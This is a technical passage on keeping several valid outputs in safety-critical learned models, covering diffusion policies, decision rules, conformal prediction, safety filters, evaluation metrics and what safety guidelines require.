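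Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, found that diffusion policies can rarely choose one of two equally good actions even when the training data are perfectly balanced. They used the Push-T task with the block turned 180° from its target, so that pushing it clockwise or anticlockwise works equally well. They put each demonstration and its mirror image in the same training batch. Each of the ten policies they trained still preferred one direction, which varied between policies, and pushed the block that way in 97.6% of runs on average. An exact calculation from the same demonstrations, without a trained network, produced both directions about equally often, so the imbalance came from what the networks had learned.

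This makes the results of Pan and colleagues harder to interpret. If a flow policy drops one of two branches, its samples form a single cluster and averaging them is harmless, as it was in those tests. The tests show that the trained policies had only one branch, but the demonstrations may have had more.

To preserve the branches, Zhang and colleagues paired each action in training with a similar noise sample instead of a random one. In Push-T, the less common direction rose from 2.4% to 35% of runs, and the block covered about 95% of its target area with either method. In a harder task with four ways of rotating an object, the ordinary policy never used one of the four and succeeded in 87% of runs. The modified policy used all four, but the one it added worked only 40% of the time, so overall success fell to 73%. A developer who compared only success rates would have chosen the policy that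 never used one of the rotations.

### Combining regression and diffusion in driving

Machado and Antonelo tested a compromise in CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained the policy on about 16,200 examples from 34 routes through a simulated town. Its input was an overhead view of the road that did not show the planned route, so it had no information about which way to turn at a junction. The table gives the average distance driven before a serious error, in the simulator's units, with the shortest and longest drives in brackets.

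| Policy | Training town | New town |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 125 (same path every time) | 71 (same path every time) |
| Diffusion | 52 (1–121) | 166 (7–364) |
| Diffusion with regression in training | 305 (117–360) | 384 (150–429) |

The plain diffusion policy could turn left or right at the same junction, but it drove so inconsistently that in the training town it covered less than half the distance of the regression policy. The combined method adds a second output to the network, which predicts the driver's action directly. Its training loss is

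$$\alpha\,E_{\text{regression}}+(1-\alpha)\,E_{\text{diffusion}},$$

with α falling from 1 to 0.01 during training. Both outputs use the same image features, so the regression term helps the network learn useful ones. The developer then discards the regression output, and the diffusion part does the driving.

The evidence for this method is still limited. Machado and Antonelo trained only two policies of each kind and tested each from a single starting point. They switched off the checks for red lights and stop signs and left moving traffic to future work. In the new town, the version that drove farthest mostly followed the same loop, and the clearest examples of different routes came from other stages of training that they selected by eye. The results therefore support the claim of more reliable driving more strongly than the claim that the policy keeps its variety.

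With the planned route added to the image, even the regression policy completed 83% of the allowed driving time on average, and both diffusion policies completed all of it. Showing the route removes the ambiguity at junctions, just as knowing the gear removes it for engine speed. *MARS Policy* proposes another compromise, a policy that generates varied actions only where the choice matters and behaves like regression elsewhere.

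### What success rates miss

None of these benchmarks measures how a policy handles a rare but dangerous situation. If a branch matters in 1 run out of 1,000 and the policy always fails there, the policy's success rate falls by 0.1 percentage points. Datres and colleagues used 600 runs for several of their simulated tasks, a large number for the field. With a success rate of 95%, chance alone would shift the result by about 0.9 points, and the 600 runs would have a 55% probability of not including the situation.

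In a control task, losing a branch may do no harm for a long time. The surgical policy that used only one side succeeded 17 times out of 20. But if an instrument blocked that side, the policy would have no alternative, even though half its demonstrations showed one. Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason to preserve branches, although they tested their policies only where every branch was possible.

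The good results for regression do not carry over to monitors, because one valid output is not enough for a monitor. A monitor may also have only a few sensors and years of recordings, and a regression network trained on such dense data does converge on the average of the valid outputs.

A generative policy is not enough either if the right action depends on something the sensors don't record. Suppose drivers brake hard on 2% of their approaches to a junction because they hear a siren, and the recordings contain no sound. A regression policy learns to brake very slightly every time. A diffusion policy that has lost the rare branch never brakes hard. One that reproduces the drivers' behaviour perfectly brakes hard on 2% of approaches, but at random. *MOSS* (2026) points out that random sampling largely determines which branch a generative policy carries out. When there is a siren, the policy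 therefore still fails to brake hard 98% of the time, and the car needs a microphone to do better.

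## Choosing one action from several predicted outputs

A distributional model returns several outputs, but the system that uses it usually has to do one thing, such as stop a process or steer to the left. A careless choice at this step can waste everything the model has learned. The mean of a mixture density network is

$$\langle t\mid x\rangle=\sum_k\alpha_k(x)\,\mu_k(x),$$

and Bishop notes that this is the same function that an ordinary network learns from squared error. At the two-branch pressure reading, where the pressure is 0.30 with probability 0.98 and 0.90 with probability 0.02, it gives 0.312. If the operators' display shows only this number, they are no better off than with the old network. This can easily happen when a developer installs a new model behind software that expects a single value.

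The mean is still the right number for some purposes, such as estimating the total fuel consumption of a thousand journeys, because errors on individual journeys largely cancel out. A decision about one pressure vessel at one moment depends on a single prediction, so there are no other errors to offset its own.

### Rules for a single decision

The simplest alternative is to act on the most probable branch. This works well when every branch is a valid action, as with the robot arm's two elbow positions. For the pressure vessel, it gives 0.30 every time, so it would never alert the operators to a stuck valve.

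When the branches are possible states of the world, the choice of action should depend on their consequences as well as their probabilities. Suppose continuing the process causes no loss if the pressure is 0.30 and a loss of 1,000 if it is 0.90, while stopping causes a loss of 5 in either case.

| Action | Pressure 0.30 (98%) | Pressure 0.90 (2%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 1,000 | 20 |
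| Stop | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Stopping is the better choice, although the safe branch is 49 times as likely as the dangerous one. The two actions have the same expected loss when the probability of high pressure is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, and stopping is better at any higher probability. The model's estimate of 2% therefore doesn't have to be very accurate. If it were off by a fifth, the probability would still be between 1.6% and 2.4%, and the decision would be the same.

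Stopping only at the 5% of readings that have two branches costs 0.25 per reading, averaged over all readings, compared with 1 for never stopping and 5 for always stopping.

This rule works even though nobody can put an exact price on an explosion or an injury, because only the relative severity of the two mistakes matters. With a 2% probability of high pressure, one should stop if the accident is more than 50 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, and people can often agree on that without agreeing on a price. Bishop describes the same method for classifiers, where the choice depends on a table of how bad each mistake is, called a *loss matrix*. Picking the most probable category is the special case in which all mistakes are equally bad.

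Another rule is to take only actions that are acceptable in every branch whose probability exceeds a threshold. This rule doesn't require a numerical estimate of how bad each outcome would be, but its results depend heavily on the threshold. Gavriil, Guseinov and colleagues (2020), in *Computational Design of Cold Bent Glass Façades*, trained a mixture density network on about 1.5 million simulated glass panels. A flat panel bent onto a curved frame can have more than one stable shape, and the stress can differ greatly between them. If the network gives one shape a probability above 95%, the program discards the alternative. Otherwise, it keeps both and selects one for its lower stress, smoothness or fit to the architect's design.

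That threshold is reasonable for a design tool, where people choose which shape to build and a very low probability mainly means that the network is unsure of its prediction. In the pressure monitor, it would discard the stuck-valve branch. A threshold based on the costs above would be 0.5%, but even that would discard ten dangerous branches with a probability of 0.4% each, although their combined probability is 4%.

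A limit on the failure probability avoids this problem because it applies to the sum over all branches. The developer excludes every action whose total exceeds the limit, then picks the cheapest of the rest. This suits systems for which a standard or a regulator has already set the limit. The limit should apply to each decision separately. If the process never stops, the pressure exceeds 0.80 in an average of 1 in 1,000 readings, so an average limit of 1 in 1,000 would allow the process to continue even at readings where the chance of exceeding 0.80 is 2%. Small risks also accumulate. Over 1,000 independent decisions, each with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure is about 10%.

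If no action meets the limit, or if the input is so unlike the training data that the model's probabilities are unreliable, the system should go to a safe state or hand over to a person. Handing over can also be worthwhile when the model is working well. If a technician can check the valve before any harm occurs, the process has to stop only in the 2% of cases where the valve has stuck. The average loss from stopping then falls from 5 to 0.1, so the inspection is worthwhile if it adds a loss of less than 4.9.

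Handing over to a person requires a safe state and enough time for the person to act. Operators can often shut down a chemical process, but a car on a motorway can't always stop safely. The person also needs to see both pressures and their probabilities, because a technician who saw only 0.312 would have no reason to look at the valve.

### Prediction sets with a calibrated error rate

All these rules except handing over rely on the model's probabilities, which may be wrong. *Conformal prediction* uses held-out data to turn a model's predictions into sets of outputs that contain the true output with a chosen probability. Park, Park and Chang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models*, set out the usual version:

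1. Train the model on part of the data and keep n other records for calibration.
2. Choose a score that measures how badly an output fits the model's prediction, such as its distance from the predicted value.
3. Calculate the score of each calibration record.
4. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted error rate.
5. For a new input, return every output whose score is no higher than this.

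With 999 calibration records and a permitted error rate of 5%, the cutoff is the 950th lowest score. If the new record comes from the same source as the calibration records, its score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. This probability holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model produces large sets. It no longer holds if conditions change after calibration, such as when an ageing valve starts to stick more often.

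The shape of the set depends on the score. If the score is the distance from a predicted value, the set is a single interval, which has to include the gap between the branches when there are two. A score that is high wherever the predicted probability density is low can instead produce a set of separate intervals.

*Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection* (Wu, Lohmanova and colleagues, 2026) compared single intervals with separate intervals on simulated data with two equally common branches. The branches were 4 units apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the sets had to contain the true output 80% of the time. Two single-interval methods averaged 4.82 and 4.67 in length, while the separate intervals had a total length of 2.07. The shortest possible single interval for this distribution is about 4.67 and the shortest possible pair totals 2.05,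 so better tuning of a single interval would not have closed the gap.

Park and colleagues found the same advantage with two large pretrained models for tabular data. In their two-branch tests, with a target of 95%, separate intervals were 15–57% shorter than those from two single-interval methods. They also found that, with 1,536 labelled records, giving the model 512 and using the other 1,024 for calibration worked better than giving it all of them and trusting its probabilities.

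Shorter sets are useful, but the gap between intervals matters more for safety. Someone given one interval from 0.24 to 0.96 might reasonably prepare for a pressure of 0.60, which never occurs. Two intervals, around 0.30 and 0.90, show that the valve is either working or stuck.

The set can still leave out a rare branch. At the two-branch pressure reading, the smallest set that contains 95% of the probability runs from about 0.24 to 0.36 and excludes the high pressure. The peak at 0.90 is only 1/49 as high as the one at 0.30, so it enters the set only when the target rises to about 97.5%. At 99%, the set consists of 0.21 to 0.39 and 0.87 to 0.93. Wu and colleagues point out that this change is abrupt, because a whole interval disappears when the cutoff rises above the weaker peak. A slightly different calibration sample could therefore determine whether the operators see the dangerous pressure.

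### Coverage on average and at each input

A set's *coverage* is the probability that it contains the true output. Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over all inputs. Only 1 reading in 1,000 has a high pressure, so sets that miss every high pressure can still have 99.9% coverage.

Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, proves what the average implies about individual inputs. If the permitted error rate is α, then for any share δ,

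$$\text{at least } 1-\delta \text{ of inputs have coverage of at least } 1-\frac{\alpha}{\delta}.$$

With an average error rate of 5%, at least half of the inputs have coverage of 90% or more, and at least nine-tenths have coverage of 50% or more. The worst 5% of inputs have no guarantee. In the pressure example, exactly 5% of inputs have two branches, so the sets could fail at all of them and the average error rate could still be 5%.

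The bound is tighter if coverage varies little between inputs. Colombo estimated the variance of coverage on four data sets and got values between 0.007 and 0.015. With a variance of 0.01, the guaranteed coverage for nine-tenths of inputs rises from 50% to 65%.

No method can guarantee useful coverage at every input without assumptions about the data. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) proves this for conformal methods, and *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) explains why. The guarantee would have to hold even for the worst conceivable distribution at each input. When inputs vary continuously, the calibration data almost never contain the exact input in question, so they can't rule out that distribution, and the sets become infinitely long on average. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) therefore relies mainly on the average guarantee.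 It adds a local version for problems with few inputs and a smooth relation, where nearby records are informative, but the guarantee is then only approximate.

A developer can at least check whether coverage is uneven. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, train a classifier to predict from the input whether the set will contain the true output. If coverage is 95% everywhere, no classifier can do better than predicting a 95% probability for every input. A classifier that does better on new records has identified inputs where coverage is above or below 95%. In one simulated example, the classifier detected an average deviation of 7.6 percentage points from the target. The true deviation may be larger, because an imperfect classifier detects only part of it.

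The operators of the pressure monitor need a coverage guarantee for the dangerous pressures. Even 95% coverage at every input does not provide one, because a set that contains only the ordinary pressures can achieve it. Conformal prediction can provide the guarantee if the developer calibrates separately for different kinds of output, an option that Colombo mentions.

For pressures above 0.80, the developer would set the cutoff using only calibration records from that range. The sets would then contain the true pressure in at least 95% of dangerous cases on average. The rule would be to stop whenever a set includes any pressure above 0.80. This requires at least 19 dangerous records, and so about 19,000 calibration records in total. If the model doesn't separate risky readings from ordinary ones, most sets will include high pressures and the alarm will sound almost constantly.

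### Two planning designs

A self-driving car has to choose a whole path while other drivers may do several different things. *CogDrive* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reviews the usual approaches. Planning for the most likely behaviour is fast but fails when a driver does something rare and dangerous. Methods that weigh all the possibilities are slow in heavy traffic. A car that tries to avoid every possible conflict over a long period may stop and never get through a junction.

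CogDrive, published in December 2025, predicts six ways the traffic may develop, each with a probability. It then plans a path shaped like a tree, with a short trunk that has to be safe under all the predicted behaviours, followed by one branch for each behaviour. The trunk lasts longer than the interval between plans, so the car has a new plan before it reaches the branches. It can therefore put off the choice until it has seen more of what the other driver is doing. The planning formula adds up a penalty for each branch without weighting by probability, so a rare behaviour counts as much as a common one.

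The next stage, which refines the car's own path, uses an average again. The program starts from the probability-weighted mean of the predicted paths, makes several slightly altered copies, and adjusts them until they keep clear of other vehicles and the edge of the road. This kind of adjustment finds solutions close to where it starts, so starting midway between two good routes could still produce a poor route.

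The published results mostly concern the predictions. On Argoverse 2, a large collection of recorded traffic, CogDrive had a miss rate of 12.0%, compared with 12.6% for the best earlier methods compared. A miss is a predicted final position more than 2 metres from the true one. A plan that is safe under all predicted behaviours can therefore still be unsafe in what actually happens, although errors are smaller over the short trunk than at the end of a six-second prediction.

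The planner's design is sensible but largely untested. The only evidence comes from one simulated junction, where the car slowed down while it was unclear whether an oncoming vehicle would give way, and accelerated once that became likely. The other vehicles replayed recorded movements and couldn't react to the car. Huang and colleagues report no collision rates and no comparison with a planner that lacks the shared trunk.

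Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, deal with a different situation, in which the branches are the car's own options. A *safety filter* checks the action that a learned policy proposes and changes it as little as possible to make it safe. Most such filters start from a single proposed path. In this design, published in November 2026, the policy proposes paths to four parking spaces, and the filter treats them as a mixture of four bell curves with weights α, centres μ and covariances Σ. It then looks for the path s that minimises

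$$-\ln\sum_{m=1}^{4}\alpha_m\,\mathcal N(s;\mu_m,\Sigma_m)$$

among the paths that the car can drive without hitting anything. A path between two distant proposals has a low density under the mixture, so the filter has no reason to choose the average. If an obstacle blocks the most probable path, the minimum moves to another one without any special rule for switching.

Jun and Joa compared this filter with two others in simulated car parks. One followed only the most probable path. The other made each of the four paths safe separately and then chose the one with the best short-term reward. In half of the 100 scenarios, a wall blocked the paths that were initially most probable. The table shows how many times out of 50 the car reached a parking space when the filters planned 1 or 2 seconds ahead.

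| Filter | Blocked, 1 s | Blocked, 2 s | Open, 1 s | Open, 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable path | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Four paths separately | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Whole mixture | 48 | 50 | 50 | 49 |

No car with a filter hit anything. In the failures that Jun and Joa describe, the car stopped and got no further, which is safe in a car park but might not be on a road. The most-probable-path filter did slightly better than the new one in the open layout at 2 seconds, so the new filter's advantage comes mainly from cases where the preferred path is blocked or the filter's lookahead is too short.

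The whole-mixture filter took about 80 milliseconds per decision with four paths, within the simulation's 100-millisecond time step. Filtering the paths separately took 237 to 351 milliseconds. The tests included only stationary obstacles, and the method doesn't guarantee that choosing a safe path now will leave the car with one at the next step.

The two designs suit different problems. The filter can discard three of its four options because any free parking space will do. A planner can't control what an oncoming driver does, so if it used only one convenient prediction from the mixture, its plan would depend on the driver cooperating.

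### Switching from one moment to the next

Both planners make a new decision several times a second, and choices that are sensible individually can be bad in sequence. Bishop plotted the centre of the most probable component against the input and found that it jumps wherever a different component becomes the most probable. Near such a jump, a little sensor noise can change the choice. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle with equally good routes on the left and right. If the preferred side changes every tenth of a second, the steering corrections cancel out and the car drives straight at the obstacle, as it would with a network that returned the average. A generative policy that draws a new random sample at each step has the same problem.

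Even a single switch can make a robot arm's hand overshoot its target, because the arm straightens during the switch.

One remedy is to start each new plan from the previous one, as CogDrive does. The optimisation then searches near the previous plan, so it tends to stay on the same branch, though this isn't guaranteed. A robot arm's controller can similarly choose the solution closest to the current joint angles.

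The developer can also require a margin before switching. For example, a car that has started to pass on the left might change sides only when the probability of the right-hand route exceeds 70%. The car could also carry out several actions from one sample before drawing the next, but it then reacts later to anything unexpected. The developer should apply any of these methods only while the current branch remains safe. In the blocked car parks, the filter that kept to the most probable path never reached a space.

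An estimator needs a different remedy, because staying with an earlier answer doesn't make it true. It can carry over the evidence from earlier readings to the extent that the real state persists. Suppose a monitor is 95% sure that a car is in fourth gear, and the car changes between fourth and second with a probability of 2% per second. One second later, before any new evidence, the probability of fourth gear is

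$$0.95(0.98)+0.05(0.02)\approx 0.93.$$

A new reading that fits both gears equally well leaves the probability at 93%, but a monitor that used only the latest reading would return to 50% and might display either speed.

An alarm should be easier to raise than to clear. In the pressure example, an unnecessary stop costs 5 and a missed high pressure costs 1,000, so the monitor should raise the alarm as soon as the probability of high pressure passes 0.5%. It should clear the alarm only after the probability has stayed well below 0.5% for some time, or after someone has checked the valve.

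## Testing a distributional model and the evidence an assessor should ask for

Suppose the pressure monitor gives 0.30 a probability of 98% and 0.90 a probability of 2%, and the pressure then turns out to be 0.30. The result fits the prediction, but it would fit almost as well if the model had given 0.90 a probability of zero or of 10%. Each recorded case shows only one outcome, so the other possible outcomes go unchecked. To check whether the model is right about the stuck valve, a developer has to combine many cases, or create cases in which all the possible outcomes are known.

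### What the usual measures count

Researchers who predict the paths of vehicles, pedestrians or aircraft often use the *best-of-K error*. The model returns K predictions, and the tester counts only the one closest to the recorded outcome t:

$$E_K=\min_{k=1,\dots,K}\lVert \hat t^{(k)}-t\rVert.$$

For a path, this distance is either the average over all time steps or the distance at the last step. *FlowATC* (2026), a model of aircraft movements, uses both versions with K set to 1, 5 and 20. An aircraft with a given past track may turn left, turn right, carry on or enter a holding pattern. If the score counted every prediction, a model that returned all four would score worse because of the three that didn't happen.

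*Likelihood*, the density that the model gives the recorded outcome, is easy to calculate for a mixture density network. If a model returns only samples, the tester first has to estimate a density from them. According to *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025), testers typically put a small bell curve on each sample and add the curves. The width of these curves affects the score, because wide curves put density in the gap between two branches.

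A model has good *calibration* if events happen as often as it predicts. Of all the readings at which the monitor gives a 2% probability of a pressure above 0.80, about 2% should have one. The usual check groups the readings by predicted probability, but a useless model can pass it. Only 5% of readings have a high-pressure branch, so a monitor that gives a probability of 0.1% at every reading is exactly right on average. All its readings fall into one group, so the check doesn't expose the fault. The tester has to group the readings by input as well, for example by separating the ambiguous sensor readings from the rest.

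A model can have high *coverage*, the share of recorded outcomes that fall inside its prediction sets, and still miss a rare branch, as happened with conformal sets. Some researchers also use "coverage" for the share of branches that a model finds, so an assessor should ask which definition a test report uses.

That share is the most direct measure of lost branches, but the tester needs to know which branches exist. Tokoro, Taketsugu and Ukita (2025), in *MMCM*, calculate it for models that predict how a person will move, together with a second number that penalises impossible predictions:

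$$C=\frac{\text{valid branches that the predictions reach}}{\text{valid branches}},\qquad V=\frac{\text{predictions in a valid branch}}{\text{all predictions}}.$$

The combined score of C and V is 2CV/(C + V), which is high only if both are high. A model that scatters its predictions everywhere gets a high C but a low V.

Tokoro and colleagues defined the branches by compressing each recorded movement to two numbers and sorting the results into 324 clusters. A cluster counted as valid for a test case if someone in a similar starting pose had gone on to move that way. They then gave seven models half a second of movement and had each make 50 predictions of the next two seconds. On average, the models reached only 47–57% of the valid branches. HumanMAC reached the smallest share but had the second-lowest best-of-50 error. In one test case, all 50 of its predictions fell into two branches, 15%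 of the valid ones.

These shares are probably too low. The researchers matched starting poses on a single frame, but the models received 25. Someone walking and someone standing still can briefly have the same pose, and a model given frames of the walking can correctly rule out some of the branches counted as valid. An assessor should therefore check that the tester defined the branches from the same information that the model receives.

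Tokoro and colleagues also started with a complete set of predictions and removed the rarest branches step by step. The combined score fell sharply, while an error based on the closest predictions rose only slowly. When they added impossible movements instead, the closest-prediction error didn't change. This type of error doesn't penalise impossible predictions, because an extra prediction can never make the closest one worse.

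### How an average score hides a missing branch

Suppose an oncoming car goes straight on with probability 0.98 and turns with probability 0.02, and the two paths end 10 metres apart. A model that predicts only the straight path is wrong by 10 metres in 2% of cases, which adds just 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 metres to its average error.

A correct model doesn't necessarily do better. If it draws K random samples, it may not draw the path that the car actually takes. Ignoring small errors within each branch, its average error is

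$$10\left(0.02\times0.98^K+0.98\times0.02^K\right)\text{ metres}.$$

| Number of samples K | Correct model | Model without the turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 m | 0.20 m |
| 5 | 0.18 m | 0.20 m |
| 20 | 0.13 m | 0.20 m |
| 100 | 0.03 m | 0.20 m |

With one sample, the faulty model has about half the error of the correct one. With five samples, their errors differ by 2 centimetres. A developer who selects models by this score could easily discard the better one. If the records show which path each car took, the tester can avoid this by reporting the error separately for each branch. The faulty model then has an error of 0 metres when the car goes straight on and 10 metres when it turns.

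Average likelihood falls more sharply when the model misses a branch altogether. If the pressure model has only a narrow bell curve at 0.30, its log-likelihood for a single reading of 0.90 is about 196 units lower than the correct model's. Averaged over all readings, the difference is about 0.2 per reading, which is easy to see, but it appears only if the test set contains a reading from the missing branch.

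A badly wrong probability is much harder to detect. Suppose the model includes the high pressure but gives it a weight of 0.002 instead of 0.02. At the ambiguous readings, the average loss rises by

$$0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.998}+0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.002}\approx 0.028,$$

and over all readings by 0.0014. It would take roughly 10,000 test records for this difference to reach twice its standard error. Yet the model underestimates the danger by a factor of ten, and with the costs used earlier, the process would continue when it should stop.

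### A study of who passes first

When two cars approach a junction from different directions, an automated car needs to know which of them will go first. A prediction can be close to the recorded path and still get this order wrong. *Mode Collapse Happens* (Hugenholtz, Meszaros et al., 2025) therefore tests whether models predict the right order, and whether they keep predicting both orders for as long as both are possible.

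The researchers determined which car crossed first from the line that joins the two cars. As the cars cross, this line turns clockwise if one goes first and counterclockwise if the other does. Adding up the changes in its angle gives the direction of the turn, even for an inaccurate prediction. To find out which orders were physically possible, the researchers simulated one car accelerating while the other braked, and then the reverse, within comfortable limits. They counted an order as possible if the cars didn't collide.

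For each moment, the researchers recorded three results. The prediction was *correct* if the model's most probable forecast predicted the order that occurred, and *covered* if at least one of its forecasts did. A *mode collapse* occurred if a feasible order was missing from all the forecasts. They stopped counting once only one order remained feasible, because there was nothing left to predict.

The test used nuScenes, a collection of traffic recordings made from a moving car. The researchers defined a safety-critical interaction as one in which two road users started on different paths and reached a shared stretch of road within six seconds of each other. Of 16,756 pairs of road users, 351 (2.1%) met this definition. The data reserved for validation contained only 41 such pairs.

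AgentFormer, a neural network, made five forecasts for all the vehicles in a scene together. For comparison, a constant-velocity model projected each car forward at its current speed and direction. An "oracle" was given the cars' paths in advance but not their speeds, and built five forecasts from combinations of braking, accelerating and constant speed. The table gives the results for six-second forecasts.

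| Result | AgentFormer | Constant velocity | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable forecast has the right order | 74.0% | 80.6% | 86.0% |
| At least one forecast has the right order | 89.3% | 80.6% | 100% |
| A feasible order is missing | 69.8% | 100% | 18.6% |
| Right order still missing just before it becomes inevitable | 2 of 41 pairs | 1 of 41 pairs | 0 of 41 pairs |

The constant-velocity model did better than AgentFormer's single forecast, so the cars' current motion often determines the order. AgentFormer's advantage came from its alternative forecasts, which raised its share of correct orders from 74.0% to 89.3%.

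The collapse rate of 69.8% is less alarming than it sounds because it counts every feasible order, however unlikely. The rate also rose as the cars got closer, when the alternative order usually becomes less likely. Hugenholtz and colleagues consider most of these cases unproblematic. The two pairs for which AgentFormer lacked the right order until the end are more worrying, but with only 41 pairs, the true rate of such failures could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 17%.

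Comparing forecasts with the recording is not enough, as one scene shows. At all 11 time steps, at least one AgentFormer forecast had the cars going in the order that occurred, so coverage was 100%. But at nine of those steps, all five forecasts had the same car going first. If the other car had gone first, the model would have been wrong at those nine steps.

The ranking by distance error was different. AgentFormer's best-of-five error, averaged along the path, was 2.86 metres, against 3.56 for the oracle, although the oracle always included the right order. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the distances came from all vehicles in the validation data and the orders from only 41 pairs. The oracle was also designed for crossing cars, not for small distance errors. Still, a buyer who saw only the distance errors would have picked AgentFormer. Its average error at the end of the path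 was 6.48 metres, so another 0.2 metres from a missing branch would be easy to overlook.

The study also included Categorical Traffic Transformer, which is meant to generate a separate forecast for each type of interaction. The researchers could not reproduce its published results. In their tests, all its forecasts for a scene were identical, and they had to fill in missing ones by assuming that the road user stood still. Its score of 49.3% on three-second forecasts therefore doesn't show how well the method itself works.

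### Tests with known branches

A simulator can produce the same input from different hidden states. For the pressure monitor, the developer simulates the vessel once with a working valve and once with a stuck one, under conditions that give the same sensor reading. The tester then knows that 0.30 and 0.90 are both valid and can check that the model returns both. The simulator must include the fault, because otherwise a model that has lost the stuck-valve output would still pass.

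The developer can do the same on a test rig by locking the valve in the stuck position. A few rig trials are also the best check on the simulator, because they show whether a real stuck valve produces the simulated readings.

Such trials show whether the model includes the branch, but not how probable the branch is. For that, one needs to know how often valves stick in operation. Suppose the maintenance records show a stuck valve at 1 reading in 1,000, and the trials show that a stuck valve always produces one of the ambiguous readings, which make up 5% of all readings. The weight of the high-pressure branch, averaged over those readings, should then be

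$$\frac{0.001\times 1}{0.05}=0.02.$$

This calculation doesn't use the model's training data, so it is a genuinely independent check on the model's 2%.

Testing rare branches on purpose also takes far less data. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor overlooks a high pressure at fewer than 1 reading in 100,000, an assessor would need about 300,000 independent readings from normal operation without a miss. On a rig, 299 independent stuck-valve trials without a miss show with the same confidence that the monitor overlooks at most 1% of stuck valves. Since a valve is stuck at only 1 reading in 1,000, the overall miss rate is again at most 1 in 100,000.

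The smaller test is valid only if the sticking rate is right and the trials resemble the ways in which valves stick in practice. If a valve can also stick half open, trials with a closed valve do not cover that case. Running all 299 trials at one reading would test the model only once, because the model returns the same distribution whenever it receives the same reading. The trials have to cover the range of temperatures, flows and sensor readings that occur with stuck valves.

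Developers sometimes also add extra rare cases to the training data, which changes the probabilities the model learns. If the developer makes stuck-valve records ten times as common, the odds of high pressure at the ambiguous reading rise tenfold from 0.02/0.98, and the model learns a probability of about 17%. Dividing the model's odds by ten restores the 2%. The assessor should ask whether the developer made this correction, and whether the calibration test used data with the natural proportions.

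Nobody has a complete list of the hidden states in traffic, so developers search recordings for rare situations. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Waymo team selected 11 types of unusual situation, such as a flock of birds crossing the road, from 6.4 million miles of driving logs, and that together these made up 0.03% of the data.

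Xiong and colleagues trained a network to give each traffic segment a risk score, so that testers can start with the most hazardous. On one data set, a hazardous segment scored higher than an ordinary one about 79% of the time. This helps with sorting but would leave many hazards far down the list. The training scores also come from the recorded movements, so a situation in which something dangerous could have happened but didn't may get a low score, even though a lost branch is hardest to notice in such situations.

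The tests so far check the model on its own. In a *closed-loop* test, the model's output controls a simulated machine, whose movements determine the next input. Hugenholtz and colleagues replayed recordings, so the other cars could not respond to the automated car. They point out that judging the danger of a missing branch requires a closed-loop simulation with a planner.

A good closed-loop test starts the same scene several times and forces a different branch each time. In one run the oncoming driver gives way, and in the next the driver goes first. If the automated car handles both safely, the branch missing from its forecasts did no harm in that scene. If it crashes only when the driver takes the missing branch, the developer can add that branch to the forecasts by hand and run the scene again. A safe rerun would show that the prediction caused the crash and not, for instance, slow brakes.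 The simulated driver has to react realistically, because a driver who never brakes makes every planner look worse than it is.

### The Lloyd's Register guideline

The earlier advice on multivalued mappings comes from Lloyd's Register guideline 4.2.14, which Fischer revised in 1997. A developer who models the conditional density and finds several branches has to keep that model, but may look for another solution if there is only one branch. For a known inverse problem, a single inverse model is acceptable "if only one branch is required".

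An assessor should ask the developer to justify using only one branch, even though the guideline does not require it. A reason that is adequate for a robot arm would not be adequate for a pressure monitor.

The guideline also has a loophole. If a mixture density network has lost a branch, the mapping appears single-valued, and the guideline then permits a single-valued network. Another of Fischer's guidelines helps by calling for measures against poor training results, such as starting from several sets of random weights. The assessor should ask to see the branches found in every run, including the runs the developer rejected.

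The testing guidelines require the developer to document each test case's inputs, expected outputs and pass criteria. For a distributional model, the expected output has to be every branch and its probability. A tester who expects only the recorded value would count the prediction of 0.90 as a mistake 98% of the time.

Nabney and colleagues, who describe the guidelines as generally not prescriptive about methods, tried them on the sleep monitor and the engine controller. The sleep monitor's developers had set performance targets only at the end, and nobody had asked clinicians how serious each kind of misclassification would be. Both omissions would matter for a distributional model too. Without a target set in advance, a developer can choose whichever score looks best, and without knowing how serious each error is, nobody can say how small a probability the model has to get right. Fischer's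 thesis does not include a trial of the revised guideline on multivalued mappings.

### What current documents ask for

The main general document is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Its clause on verification and validation does not mention inputs with several valid outputs. An assessor who follows it could therefore miss that a network averages two valid outputs, and approve it.

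Several of its recommendations are useful all the same. It starts from the hazard analysis and asks four questions about the test data. In the pressure example, they become:

1. Do the data include stuck valves?
2. Do they include all the reasonable ways in which a valve can stick?
3. Is there enough varied data for each of these?
4. Do the model's results stay stable under the small input changes one would expect?

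The hazard analysis has to list the stuck valve first. If it does, these questions would probably lead an assessor to the missing branch.

TR 5469 suggests using test data with clear, correct and expected answers. A record from a multivalued mapping contains only one of the correct answers, so the tester has to supply the others from a simulator, a rig or knowledge of the plant. When reliable answers are scarce, TR 5469 suggests comparing different versions of a system with each other, but warns that this is likely to fail if all the versions were trained on the same data. For example, if those data contain no stuck valves, every version will output the same pressure, 0.30.

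TR 5469 also cautions that metrics can hide safety issues because they reduce information, as the 0.2-metre figure did. It says it is appropriate to make rare events with serious consequences more frequent in the input data, in proportion to their risk. This changes the probabilities a distributional model learns, which TR 5469 does not mention, so the developer has to make the correction described above.

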